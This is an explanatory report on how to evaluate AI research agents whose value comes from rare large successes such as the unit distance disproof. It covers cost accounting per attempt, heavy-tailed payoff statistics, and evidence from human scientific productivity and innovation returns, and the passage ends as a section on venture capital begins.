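# Evaluating AI research agents whose valuable outputs are rare large hits

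## Research agents and what counts as a hit

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps, such as choosing ideas, running experiments and writing proofs or reports, with little human help. By 2026 companies, universities and hobbyists were running such agents on open problems, sometimes hundreds at a time. Most runs yield little, but a few yield results that specialists had wanted for decades, and those few can account for nearly all the value. The agents are hard to evaluate because an average over all runs mostly reflects the failures, and the valuable successes are so rare that estimating how often they occur takes many runs.

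### The unit distance result

The best-known example came on 20 May, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry that Paul Erdős made in 1946. OpenAI had been running the model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether the model could contribute to research, and one of the outputs was a valid proof. OpenAI had not built the model for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular.

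The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. As Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* explains, nine dots in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. For large n, Erdős found that a grid with a finer, carefully chosen spacing gives more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model's proof shows that, for infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

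Erdős's grid consists of Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. Sawin explains in the companion paper, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, that the obvious generalisation, taking ever larger regions of one richer number system, only recovers Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the region at a fixed size and let the number system grow in degree, which amounts to using lattices of higher and higher dimension, and then projected the points onto the plane.

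The thousands of questions Erdős posed vary widely in difficulty and significance, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, produced proofs for several of them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that mathematicians generally regard those problems as low-hanging fruit, and one turned out to be from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. By contrast, Noga Alon of Princeton believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem, and Erdős had offered $500 for an answer either way. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close. Soon afterwards, four mathematicians used related techniques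 to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. It seems unlikely that any number of solutions like those from January would match the value of this result.

The value of the result is still a matter of judgement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the Erdős problems, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught mathematicians something new about discrete geometry. In his view, number theory has more to offer the field than anyone suspected, but a counterexample provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the experts who digested the proof would have found a counterexample themselves in a similar amount of time if someone had asked them to look for one. Her point bears more on how difficult the result was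 than on how valuable it is, because nobody had asked them to look.

### What a research agent does

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe AI agents as language models connected to tools and run in a loop. The loop can be very short. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on a robot-navigation research loop, describes a program called *autoresearch*, in which an agent proposes a change to some training code, trains a model briefly, and keeps the change only if a chosen metric improves. The output is a better training method. Such a loop tends to settle into small refinements of whatever already works best, because the metric doesn't show what to try next.

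Longer loops are meant to cover that choice too. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026), first builds an archive of research ideas, each with a title, a reason for interest and an experiment plan. It searches the literature and discards ideas too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the code, exploring a tree of variations and carrying the best version from each stage into the next. It takes notes after every experiment and uses the notes and plots to write a paper, which an automated reviewer scores. The team sent three of these papers to a workshop that accepts 70 per cent of submissions, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. People had selected the most promising outputs at each stage, so that success took more than three attempts.

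Later systems divide the labour further. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), one agent criticises the draft and another runs extra experiments in response. The system keeps returning to its ideas and experiments until the draft passes this review. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the human talks only to a managing agent, and after its instructions the research agent receives little except criticism and reviews. Agents that work on proofs have a simpler task. They search, calculate and rewrite until a proof passes or the budget runs out. In biology, an agent may propose a drug candidate for a laboratory to test. In AI safety, it may propose a technique, such as a way to train or monitor a model to reduce harm.

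### Attempts, payoffs and hits

An attempt is one run of an agent on one problem under a stated budget. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, and it allows each attempt $300 and 72 hours of working time. A campaign is a set of attempts by one agent or team on many problems. GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts on this benchmark form a campaign with two successes. The other four models tested did not resolve any of the conjectures.

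A run on one problem counts as one attempt, however many agents take part. OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth external force took about ten thousand agents 88 hours, and it counts as one attempt. Open-ended runs fit the definition less well. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a field and a standing instruction to make useful progress and not stop. Such runs have no fixed problem or end, so an evaluator has to decide where one attempt ends and the next begins before computing any rate.

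The payoff is the value of what an attempt produces, before its cost is subtracted. A hit is an attempt whose payoff is far above the typical one, and the hit rate is the share of attempts that are hits. "Far above" leaves room for choice, and the choice can change the hit rate a great deal. In December 2025 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open:

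| What counts as a success | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct answer | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| The same, and apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |
| New and, on its own, worth a research paper | 0 | 0% |

Even the middle figures are easy to misread. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects to treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proof, because the 13 include solutions that the agent merely found in the literature, and the 700 were "open" only in that the database listed them as open. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid part of this problem by setting the threshold beforehand. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if it came from a human.

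A hit rate over a campaign also differs from the chance of success on any one problem. Across the benchmark run and further attempts with varying budgets and set-ups, GPT-6 Astra resolved one of the 68 conjectures in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts on 56 others resolved none of them. Similarly, OpenAI's *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem* reports that the company's model, given a lot of time to think, solves the unit distance problem in almost half of its tries. In these cases, hits are rare mostly because the agent can solve only some problems at all, and much less because its results vary between attempts.

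### The basic accounting

Sorting attempts into hits and the rest gives an identity for what an attempt is worth on average:

expected net value per attempt = p × H + R − C_run − C_check

Here p is the hit rate and H the mean payoff of a hit. R, the amount ordinary results add per attempt, is (1 − p) times their mean payoff. C_run and C_check are the average costs of running an attempt and checking its output. Setting the total to zero gives the mean hit payoff at which the campaign breaks even: H = (C_run + C_check − R) / p.

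In *FrontierMath Erdős*, each attempt costs $300 and 3 per cent succeed, so one resolution costs about $10,000, with R and the checking cost close to zero. The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, so counting only the successes would give a figure more than forty times too low. Published figures often leave out the failures. *h1* (2026), which tests a theorem-proving agent on Erdős problems, follows Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus in reporting cost conditional on success. All 16 of its runs on one problem failed, so the conditional cost for that problem is undefined, however much was spent on the runs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.

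A high success rate does not necessarily mean high value. On *OEIS Open* (2026), a set of 492 minor conjectures about integer sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent with spending capped at $50 per conjecture, or at most about $170 per resolution. A resolution on *FrontierMath Erdős* would have to be worth about sixty times as much as one on *OEIS Open* to give the same return on running costs. Nobody has measured the difference in value, but a factor of sixty is not absurd, since Adamczewski and Bloom call the significance of the integer-sequence conjectures uncertain.

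R is easy to forget. According to The Decoder, mathematicians who worked with AlphaProof Nexus told its developers that even failed proofs had deepened their understanding of a problem. The eight solutions that Aletheia located or rediscovered in old papers were also useful to the people who maintain the list. R can also be negative, when a wrong result misleads people who build on it.

Checking a research agent's output can cost more than producing it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) puts an early version of The AI Scientist at about $15 per paper, less than an expert would charge to read one. Feng and colleagues could not have graded answers to all 700 problems by hand, so they first had Aletheia's verifier discard most of them. People then graded 200 answers to find 13 worth having, and spent the most effort checking whether a correct solution was already in the literature. In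 a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

### Four questions for an evaluator

People who ask how good a research agent is may want to know different things. One is whether it is better than another agent, which requires testing both on the same problems with the same budget and tools. In *AstaBench*, a suite of more than 2,400 research tasks, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier benchmarks for ignoring differences in model cost and tool access, either of which can be mistaken for a difference in ability. This comparison doesn't require estimating how much a discovery is worth, as long as the problems are of similar value.

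Judging whether an agent is worth its cost requires knowing what a solution is worth to the buyer, which a success rate doesn't measure. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that solved six of nine research problems at about $350 per problem, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four at about $12 per problem. The system therefore solved two more problems for about $3,000 more in total.

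To tell whether an agent has improved, an evaluator needs to measure it at two dates and keep everything else the same. That includes the budget, because Yamada and colleagues found that the scores of The AI Scientist's papers rose both with newer models and with more compute per paper. It also includes the problems, which are hard to keep the same if they are open. Once someone solves an open problem, the solution may enter the next model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping solved problems and comparing all models on the rest.

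How far anyone can rely on an agent's outputs depends on the share of its claimed successes that are real. Of the 200 Aletheia answers that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though all 200 had passed the agent's own verifier. Wood makes the same point about the unit distance proof, which in her words "does not show us all the times AI has claimed to have a proof" and been wrong. An agent could lead every comparison and repay its cost many times over even if most of its claims were false. Its users could accept that if they could easily filter out the false claims.

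### Cheap and costly checks

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) observes that in mathematics and program search, a computer can often verify a candidate with negligible effort as soon as an agent produces it. A program gets a score when it runs. A proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, either passes the checker or fails, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. An agent can therefore make thousands of poor attempts to find one good one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), the AlphaProof Nexus paper, reports solutions to 9 of 353 Erdős problems, and nobody had to read hundreds of failed proofs to find them.

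The unit distance proof was in ordinary mathematical prose, and checking it took longer. The researchers first asked the model to check its own work, then showed the proof to mathematicians at OpenAI. One of them dismissed it at first, but after about a day of failing to find a mistake they began to believe it. Outside specialists then checked it. Victor Wang, who co-wrote the companion paper, thinks fewer people might have been willing to go through the details of a longer argument.

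Zitnik and colleagues write that each test in biomedicine is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. Suppose an agent has the same 3 per cent hit rate and $300 running cost, but every attempt ends in a $5,000 laboratory test. By the identity above, the break-even value of a hit rises from $10,000 to about $177,000, and a fixed budget covers about one attempt for every eighteen it covered before. A safety technique can be harder still to check, because its benefit may depend on how a later, more capable AI system behaves in situations that no present test can reproduce.

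## Rare, skewed and heavy-tailed payoffs

The identity for the value of an attempt includes the mean payoff of a hit, H, but not how much payoffs vary between hits. That variation largely determines how hard an agent is to evaluate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts with a hit rate of 3 per cent and gets about 30 hits.

If every hit is worth the same, as in a benchmark that gives one point per solved problem, counting the hits is enough to measure their total value. In a campaign expected to produce 30 hits, each hit contributes about one thirtieth of the total, and the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 18 per cent from one such campaign to the next.

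Payoffs can also be skewed but light-tailed, with most hits worth less than the average and a few worth several times more. Under the exponential distribution, a standard example, the best of 30 hits is worth about four times the mean and contributes 13 per cent of the total on average. The total varies by about 26 per cent between campaigns, so the average is still a fair guide.

When payoffs are heavy-tailed, the few largest hits make up much of the total value. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 1.1, the best of a campaign's 30 hits typically contributes about a quarter of their total value, and in more than one campaign in ten it contributes over half. A campaign's total therefore depends mainly on whether it happened to produce a very large hit.

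People confuse rare, skewed and heavy-tailed payoffs because all three concentrate value in a few attempts. If 3 per cent of attempts are hits and every hit is worth the same, those 3 per cent still produce all the value, which sounds like a heavy tail. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator has to look at how value varies among the hits.

### Exponential, lognormal and power-law tails

The tail of a distribution describes the chance P(X > x) that a payoff X exceeds a large value x. Three formulas cover most of the cases that matter here:

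- Exponential: P(X > x) = e^(−x/m)
- Lognormal: P(X > x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ)
- Power law: P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^α, for x at or above x_min

In the exponential formula, m is the mean payoff. In the lognormal formula, the logarithm of the payoff follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the power law, also called the Pareto distribution, x_min is the smallest payoff and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling x divides the chance of a payoff above x by 2^α, however large x is. Many real quantities follow a power law only above some threshold.

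Two standard references, Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), use α for the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the exponent of P(X > x). An exponent of 2.1 in their notation is a tail exponent of 1.1.

The table compares the three formulas by how often a payoff exceeds a given multiple of the median.

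| Payoff exceeds | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Power law, α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × median | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 25 |
| 100 × median | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 320 |
| 1,000 × median | practically never | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10,000 × median | practically never | 1 in 485,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Mathematicians call a tail heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Wierman's *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* states this as the condition that e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Every lognormal and every power law meets this condition, including some that cause an evaluator no trouble. Taleb's *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) shows that a lognormal behaves much like a normal distribution when σ is small and much like a power law when σ is large. For an evaluator, a tail is heavy when very large payoffs are common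 enough for a few of them to dominate the total.

### Infinite variance and infinite mean

The mean of a power law is α × x_min/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is at most 1. If the payoffs are divided into tenfold ranges, starting with x_min to 10 × x_min, each range contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the range before it. With α = 1.5 that factor is 0.32, so the contributions shrink quickly and the mean is 3 × x_min. With α = 1.1 the factor is 0.79, so they shrink slowly and the mean is 11 × x_min. With α = 1 every range contributes the same amount, so the sum grows without limit.

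For the average squared payoff, the factor is 10^(2−α), so the variance is infinite when α is at most 2. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the general rule that the nth moment (the average of the nth power) is infinite exactly when α is at most n. According to Clauset and colleagues, the tail exponents of real power laws typically lie between 1 and 2. In that range the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual error bar around an average does not estimate any finite quantity.

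A payoff distribution can have an infinite mean even if every payoff is finite. As Newman explains, the average of any sample is finite, but it can differ enormously from one sample to the next. It also tends to rise as the sample grows. The largest of n payoffs grows roughly as n^(1/α), so with α = 0.8, making ten times as many attempts typically makes the largest payoff about 18 times larger and the average about 1.8 times larger. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of α below 1 for cyber losses (0.6 to 0.7), the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta (about 0.85), and the financial returns from some technological innovations.

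### One very large term

Wierman imagines adding up the heights of 50 students, and then their Instagram followers. An unusually large total height probably means that many of the students are a little taller than average, whereas a total of 1,025,000 followers probably means that one student is a celebrity with about a million. Follower counts are heavy-tailed, and when a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the usual reason is that one term is very large. Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) observes that they don't agree on its exact definition, but every version contains this idea.

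For independent payoffs from a lognormal or a power law, the usual formula is

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > t) ≈ n × P(X > t), for very large t.

The right-hand side is also approximately the chance that at least one of the n payoffs exceeds t, so the sum exceeds t about as often as the largest payoff alone does. By contrast, if two exponential payoffs, each with a mean of 1, add up to 10, every split between them is equally likely, including five and five. With a heavy tail, one is probably close to 10 and the other is ordinary.

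If an agent's total is far above expectation, the excess is therefore probably due to one attempt. But the formula applies only to extreme totals, so a moderately good total can still come from several hits.

### How much the top few hold

For a power law with α above 1, the share of the total held by the top payoffs has a simple formula. The fraction of payoffs above x is p = (x_min/x)^α, and Newman shows that they hold a share (x_min/x)^(α−1) of the total. Eliminating x gives

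share held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α).

The 80/20 rule, in which the top fifth of payoffs make up four fifths of the total, corresponds to α of about 1.16. The table gives the share of the total from the top 1 per cent, and the same figure for exponential and lognormal payoffs.

| Distribution | Share held by the top 1% | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | finite |
| Power law, α = 3 | 5% | finite |
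| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | infinite |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | infinite |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 66% | infinite |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | finite |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | finite |

The share of total value held by the largest payoffs depends more on a distribution's parameter than on its family. A power law with α = 3 is slightly less concentrated at the top than an exponential, and a lognormal with σ = 2 is more concentrated than a power law with α = 1.5. These comparisons are for a very large population, and a small sample often contains none of the payoffs that hold most of the value. The power-law formula for these shares does not apply when α is 1 or less. When α is below 1, the share held by any top fraction, however small, approaches the whole total as the sample grows.

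### Telling a lognormal from a power law

A lognormal is hard to tell apart from a power law because the two can closely resemble each other over a wide range. *Gibrat's law for cities* (Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette, 2009) rewrites the lognormal as a power law whose exponent rises slowly with x. When x grows by a factor λ, this apparent exponent rises by ln λ/(2σ²). With σ = 3.4, it rises by only 0.3 while x grows a thousandfold. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a true power law is a straight line, and the lognormal's curvature is very hard to see.

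Clauset and colleagues tested how much data it takes to distinguish a power law from other distributions. Their method fits a power law to the data and measures the largest gap between the two. It then generates many artificial samples from the fitted law, and rejects the power law if at most a tenth of them have a gap at least as large. They applied the method to samples drawn from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential. With 100 observations or fewer, it typically did not reject the power law for any of the three. Few research agents have close to 100 hits to analyse, and GPT-6 Astra had only two on *FrontierMath Erdős*.

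Larger samples don't always help distinguish a power law from a lognormal, because only the observations in the tail count. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 real data sets that others had thought might follow power laws. The power law was plausible for 17 of them, but a direct comparison ruled out the lognormal for only one of the 24. One data set held the citation counts of 415,229 scientific papers, but only about 3,500 of those were in the tail, and the comparison was inconclusive.

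A more powerful test can sometimes distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Clauset and colleagues could not tell which distribution fit the populations of US cities better. Malevergne and colleagues used the most powerful unbiased test for this comparison and concluded that the largest thousand or so cities follow a power law with α of about 1.4, while a lognormal fits the smaller ones better. However, the methods compared in *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) still misclassify some lognormal samples as power laws.

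Taleb thinks the choice between a lognormal and a power law matters little in practice for a quantity such as wealth, because a lognormal with a large σ behaves so much like a power law. Clauset and colleagues think the choice matters for predicting events larger than any in the data, since two curves that match over the observed range can differ enormously beyond it. Both points apply to research agents. An evaluator can use either curve, or simply add up the payoffs, to describe how concentrated the value of a past campaign was.

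The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters when the evaluator has to estimate the value of hits bigger than any so far. A lognormal with σ = 2 and a power law with α = 1.1 give nearly the same chance of a payoff above 1,000 times the median. Yet payoffs above 10,000 times the median contribute about 0.5 per cent of the mean under the lognormal and 37 per cent under the power law. A campaign of 500 attempts has at most about a 1 per cent chance of producing a payoff that large, so its results could hardly show which estimate is right. A funder deciding whether to pay for 100,000 attempts would need to know.

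A lognormal always has finite variance, but the variance can still be too large for that to help much. With σ = 3.4, the standard deviation is more than 300 times the mean.

### The objection that payoffs are bounded

No discovery can be worth an infinite amount, so every real payoff has a finite mean and variance, and infinite means and variances exist only in the formulas. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) makes the same point about wars, which cannot kill more people than are alive. But a bound only helps an evaluator if attempts reach it often enough to affect the results.

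*Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) makes this precise for tails with α below 2. The result depends on n × P(X > bound), the number of attempts out of n that would be expected to pass the bound if it were not there. If this number is close to zero, the sum of the payoffs behaves as though there were no bound, because the bound can change the sum only if at least one payoff would have passed it, and the chance of that is at most n × P(X > bound). If the number is large, the sum approaches a normal distribution and the usual statistics work again.

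For example, suppose each attempt costs $300 and its payoff follows a power law with α = 1.1, starting at $100. Any payoff above $1 billion counts as $1 billion. About 70 per cent of attempts then lose money, but the mean payoff is $900, so the agent is well worth running. One attempt in 500 pays more than about $28,000, and these rare attempts contribute 47 per cent of the mean.

A campaign of 500 attempts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. When that happens, the average payoff is about $480, roughly half the true average. Removing the $1 billion bound would change neither the 37 per cent nor the $480. Only one attempt in 50 million would reach the bound, so an evaluator would need to spend about $15 billion to expect one such attempt.

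If α is below 1, the mean payoff depends heavily on the bound, which nobody ever observes. With α = 0.8 and the same $1 billion bound, the mean is about $12,200. Raising the bound to $10 billion raises the mean to about $19,500, so the size of the mean depends on a guess about the most valuable discovery possible. With α = 1.1, the same change raises the mean by only about 5 per cent.

Data cannot replace that guess. Taleb and Cirillo show that bounded and unbounded tails are practically indistinguishable except near the bound, where observations are extremely unlikely. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) gives the example of pandemic deaths, which appear from the data to have an infinite mean even though the world's population limits them. Taleb and Cirillo transform the data to remove the bound, fit a tail, and then convert back to obtain a finite "shadow mean". The user must supply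 the bound, which is easy for deaths, but the greatest possible value of a mathematical or medical discovery is much less clear.

A low limit on payoffs can keep any single result from dominating the total. Suppose the same agent with α = 1.1 looks for ways to speed up one company's program, and no improvement can save more than $2,000. About 18 of 500 attempts would then save the full $2,000.

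## How value is distributed in human research, and how far skill explains it

Scholars have counted the papers, citations and profits of human research for a century. They have also tried to work out how much of a researcher's past success reflects something lasting that will also affect their next piece of work.

### Papers per author

Lotka (1926), in *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, took the ten-year index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916 and counted the entries under each author whose name began with A or B. This gave him 6,891 chemists. The number with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one paper. If that rule held exactly, 6/π² of all authors, or 61 per cent, would have a single paper, and the actual share was 58 per cent. Adding up the papers in Lotka's data gives the following shares:

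| Papers by one chemist | Share of chemists | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 17% |
| 2 to 7 | 33% | 32% |
| 8 or more | 9% | 51% |
| 32 or more (part of the row above) | 1% | 16% |

Lotka also counted the names in historical tables of physics, which listed only important contributions up to 1900. Of the 1,325 physicists, 59 per cent appeared once, and the inverse-square rule fitted even better. So the inequality also holds for important contributions.

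Under an inverse-square rule, the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n². This corresponds to a tail exponent of 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. But the rule predicts too many authors at the far end of the tail, with about 137 chemists having more than 30 papers when there were 71. A lognormal distribution also falls off faster than the rule at high paper counts. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, shows a lognormal fitted to the output of more than 3 million authors in a database of technical literature.

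Some of the inequality comes from the way people assign credit. Lotka credited all joint papers to the senior author. The most prolific chemist, Abderhalden, had 346 papers in ten years, and Lotka doubted that he had produced them without help.

Authorship of the most cited papers is even more concentrated than authorship of papers in general. The textbook chapter describes a study of over 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Fewer than 1 per cent of them published something every year, but this group produced 42 per cent of all papers and 87 per cent of those with more than 1,000 citations. The head of a large, well-funded laboratory is likely to have both a paper every year and a share in the best-known work, so steady publishing need not be the cause of the group's highly cited papers.

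### Shockley's eight factors

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, proposed an explanation in 1957. He had found that the output of researchers at several large laboratories followed a lognormal distribution. He suggested that to publish a paper a scientist has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes the journal asks for. If the chances of getting through these steps are p₁ to p₈, the rate of publication is proportional to their product:

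output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

A researcher who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of the eight steps therefore publishes 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much, without having to be extraordinary at any of them. Someone hopeless at one step publishes almost nothing, however good they are at the other seven.

The model gives a lognormal distribution because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above the median at any step is 50 per cent better at it. The logarithm of output then has a standard deviation of ln 1.5 × √8, or about 1.15. One researcher in about 430 would publish at least 25.6 times as much as the median, and the top 1 per cent would write about 12 per cent of the papers. Lotka's top 1 per cent wrote 16 per cent, so ordinary differences at each step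 would be nearly enough to explain his data.

That doesn't confirm the model, because other processes give similar curves. Readers of an ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, pointed to the Matthew effect, in which early success brings money, students and reputation, and these bring more success. Two researchers of equal ability could end up with very different levels of success. Lotka had already warned that we can infer little about the cause of such a distribution from its form.

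### The returns from inventions

Counting papers is a poor way to measure value because a minor paper counts as much as a great one, whereas money at least distinguishes between them. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) compared eight data sets on the returns from innovation and found that the top tenth of each data set accounted for between 48 and 93 per cent of its total returns. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies describe the data sets, which measure profits, royalties or market value, in a related paper. Two cover new drugs sold in the United States, 98 from the 1970s and 66 from the early 1980s.

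If value follows a power law, a top-tenth share of 48 per cent corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1.5, and a share of 93 per cent to about 1.03. If it follows a lognormal, the same shares correspond to a σ of about 1.2 and 2.8. An evaluator can manage the concentration at 48 per cent but not at 93 per cent. The top tenth of the 66 drugs is only six or seven products, so the share for that sample is uncertain.

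Scherer and Harhoff conclude that a technology programme should not be judged harshly just because most of its projects fail. A funder has to support many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success, and much of the variation remains even in a large portfolio, as expected with such heavy tails.

### Equal odds and random impact

If a few scientists produce most of the great papers, they may be better at research or may simply try more often. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's equal-odds rule favours the second explanation. It holds that a scientist's number of hits is, on average, a constant fraction of their total output:

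expected hits = ρ × number of works

Here ρ is the hit rate. The strong form of the rule gives every scientist in a field the same ρ, so a long list of hits is evidence only of many attempts. A weaker form requires only that ρ stays about the same over one person's career. Scientists would then have most of their hits in their most productive years, though each attempt in those years would be about as likely to be a hit as in any other.

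Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, found support for the weaker form. Their random-impact rule holds that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same pattern in other creative careers.

The strong form, in which everybody draws from the same distribution of impact, has less support. Some groups of scientists have high-impact papers more consistently than chance would allow if it were true. *Success and luck in creative careers* also compared models with and without personal differences, and the model with them predicted significantly better how the impact of a person's best work grows with their output.

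### The Q model

Sinatra and colleagues express the personal difference as a single number. The impact of paper α by scientist i, usually the number of citations after ten years, is

impact = Q_i × p_α

Q_i is specific to each scientist and stays constant throughout their career. The luck term p_α is drawn separately for each paper, from a lognormal distribution that is the same for everyone in the field. "Luck" here covers everything that varies from one paper to the next, including topic and timing.

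Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln Q + ln p, so averaging over many papers makes the luck cancel out. The formula, as the review *Author Impact* (2020) gives it, is

Q_i = exp(average of ln(citations) − μ_p)

where μ_p is the average of ln p in the field. Using logarithms keeps one famous paper from deciding the result. Suppose a scientist has four papers with 2, 10, 10 and 200 citations. If the best paper had 2,000 citations instead, the ordinary average would be nine times higher, while Q would rise by only 78 per cent.

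The number of papers needed to estimate a scientist's Q depends on how much the luck term varies. If ln p has a standard deviation s, the estimate of ln Q from N papers has a standard error of s/√N. If s were 1, for illustration, a paper one standard deviation luckier than the median would get 2.7 times as many citations. With 25 papers, the 95 per cent range for Q would then run from about a third below the estimate to about half above it. With the same spread, a standard test would need about 95 papers from each of two scientists to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent difference in their Q values. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a typical scientist is an author on about 2.5 papers a year, so 95 papers would take 38 years.

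In the same illustration, the luckiest of 10 papers typically has a luck term nearly 5 times the median, and the luckiest of 100 about 12 times. Writing 100 papers instead of 10 therefore improves a scientist's best paper as much as a Q 2.6 times higher would.

Sinatra and colleagues report that Q accurately predicts later citations and recognition such as prizes. This is evidence that scientists differ in a lasting way, but the nature of the difference is less certain. Sinatra said in Northeastern University's *New study* that Q "is not a measure of the quality of a scientist". It measures how other scientists perceive the work, which may depend on the author's institution, location and gender.

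### Hot streaks

The Q model assumes that a scientist's underlying level never changes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. It measured impact by citations after ten years for scientists, auction prices for artists and audience ratings for directors.

Each of a person's three best works, taken alone, fell at a random point in the career, as the random-impact rule predicts, but the three tended to cluster together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as they would be by chance, and the figures for artists and directors were similar. The clustering disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's works.

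They explain the clusters with a model in which the log of a work's impact is normally distributed around a scientist's usual level, Γ₀, except during one limited period, when it is distributed around a higher level, Γ_H. About 90 per cent of the scientists had at least one such hot streak, and 68 per cent of those had only one. Streaks most often lasted about 3.7 years. They began at random points, which is why the best single work also appears to fall at random. Scientists published no more papers than usual during a streak.

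The biggest hit was about as likely to come before the second biggest as after it. If fame from the biggest hit were the main cause of the clustering, we would expect the second biggest to usually come after it. Fame could still contribute, because a celebrated paper can draw readers to its author's earlier work.

Hot streaks make a scientist's track record harder to interpret. A career average mixes work done during a streak with work done outside it, and a five-year record may fall mostly inside a streak or entirely outside one. An employer who hires a scientist because of a streak may do so just before it ends.

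### Skilled and lucky investors

Venture capital firms offer another test of what a track record reveals, with success measured in financial returns. They raise funds from investors and use each fund to buy shares in young companies. A few great successes can make up for many failures. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, asked how well the performance of a firm's past funds predicts that of its later ones. Their data include 842 venture capital funds from 409 firms, all raised by 2001 and fully wound up.

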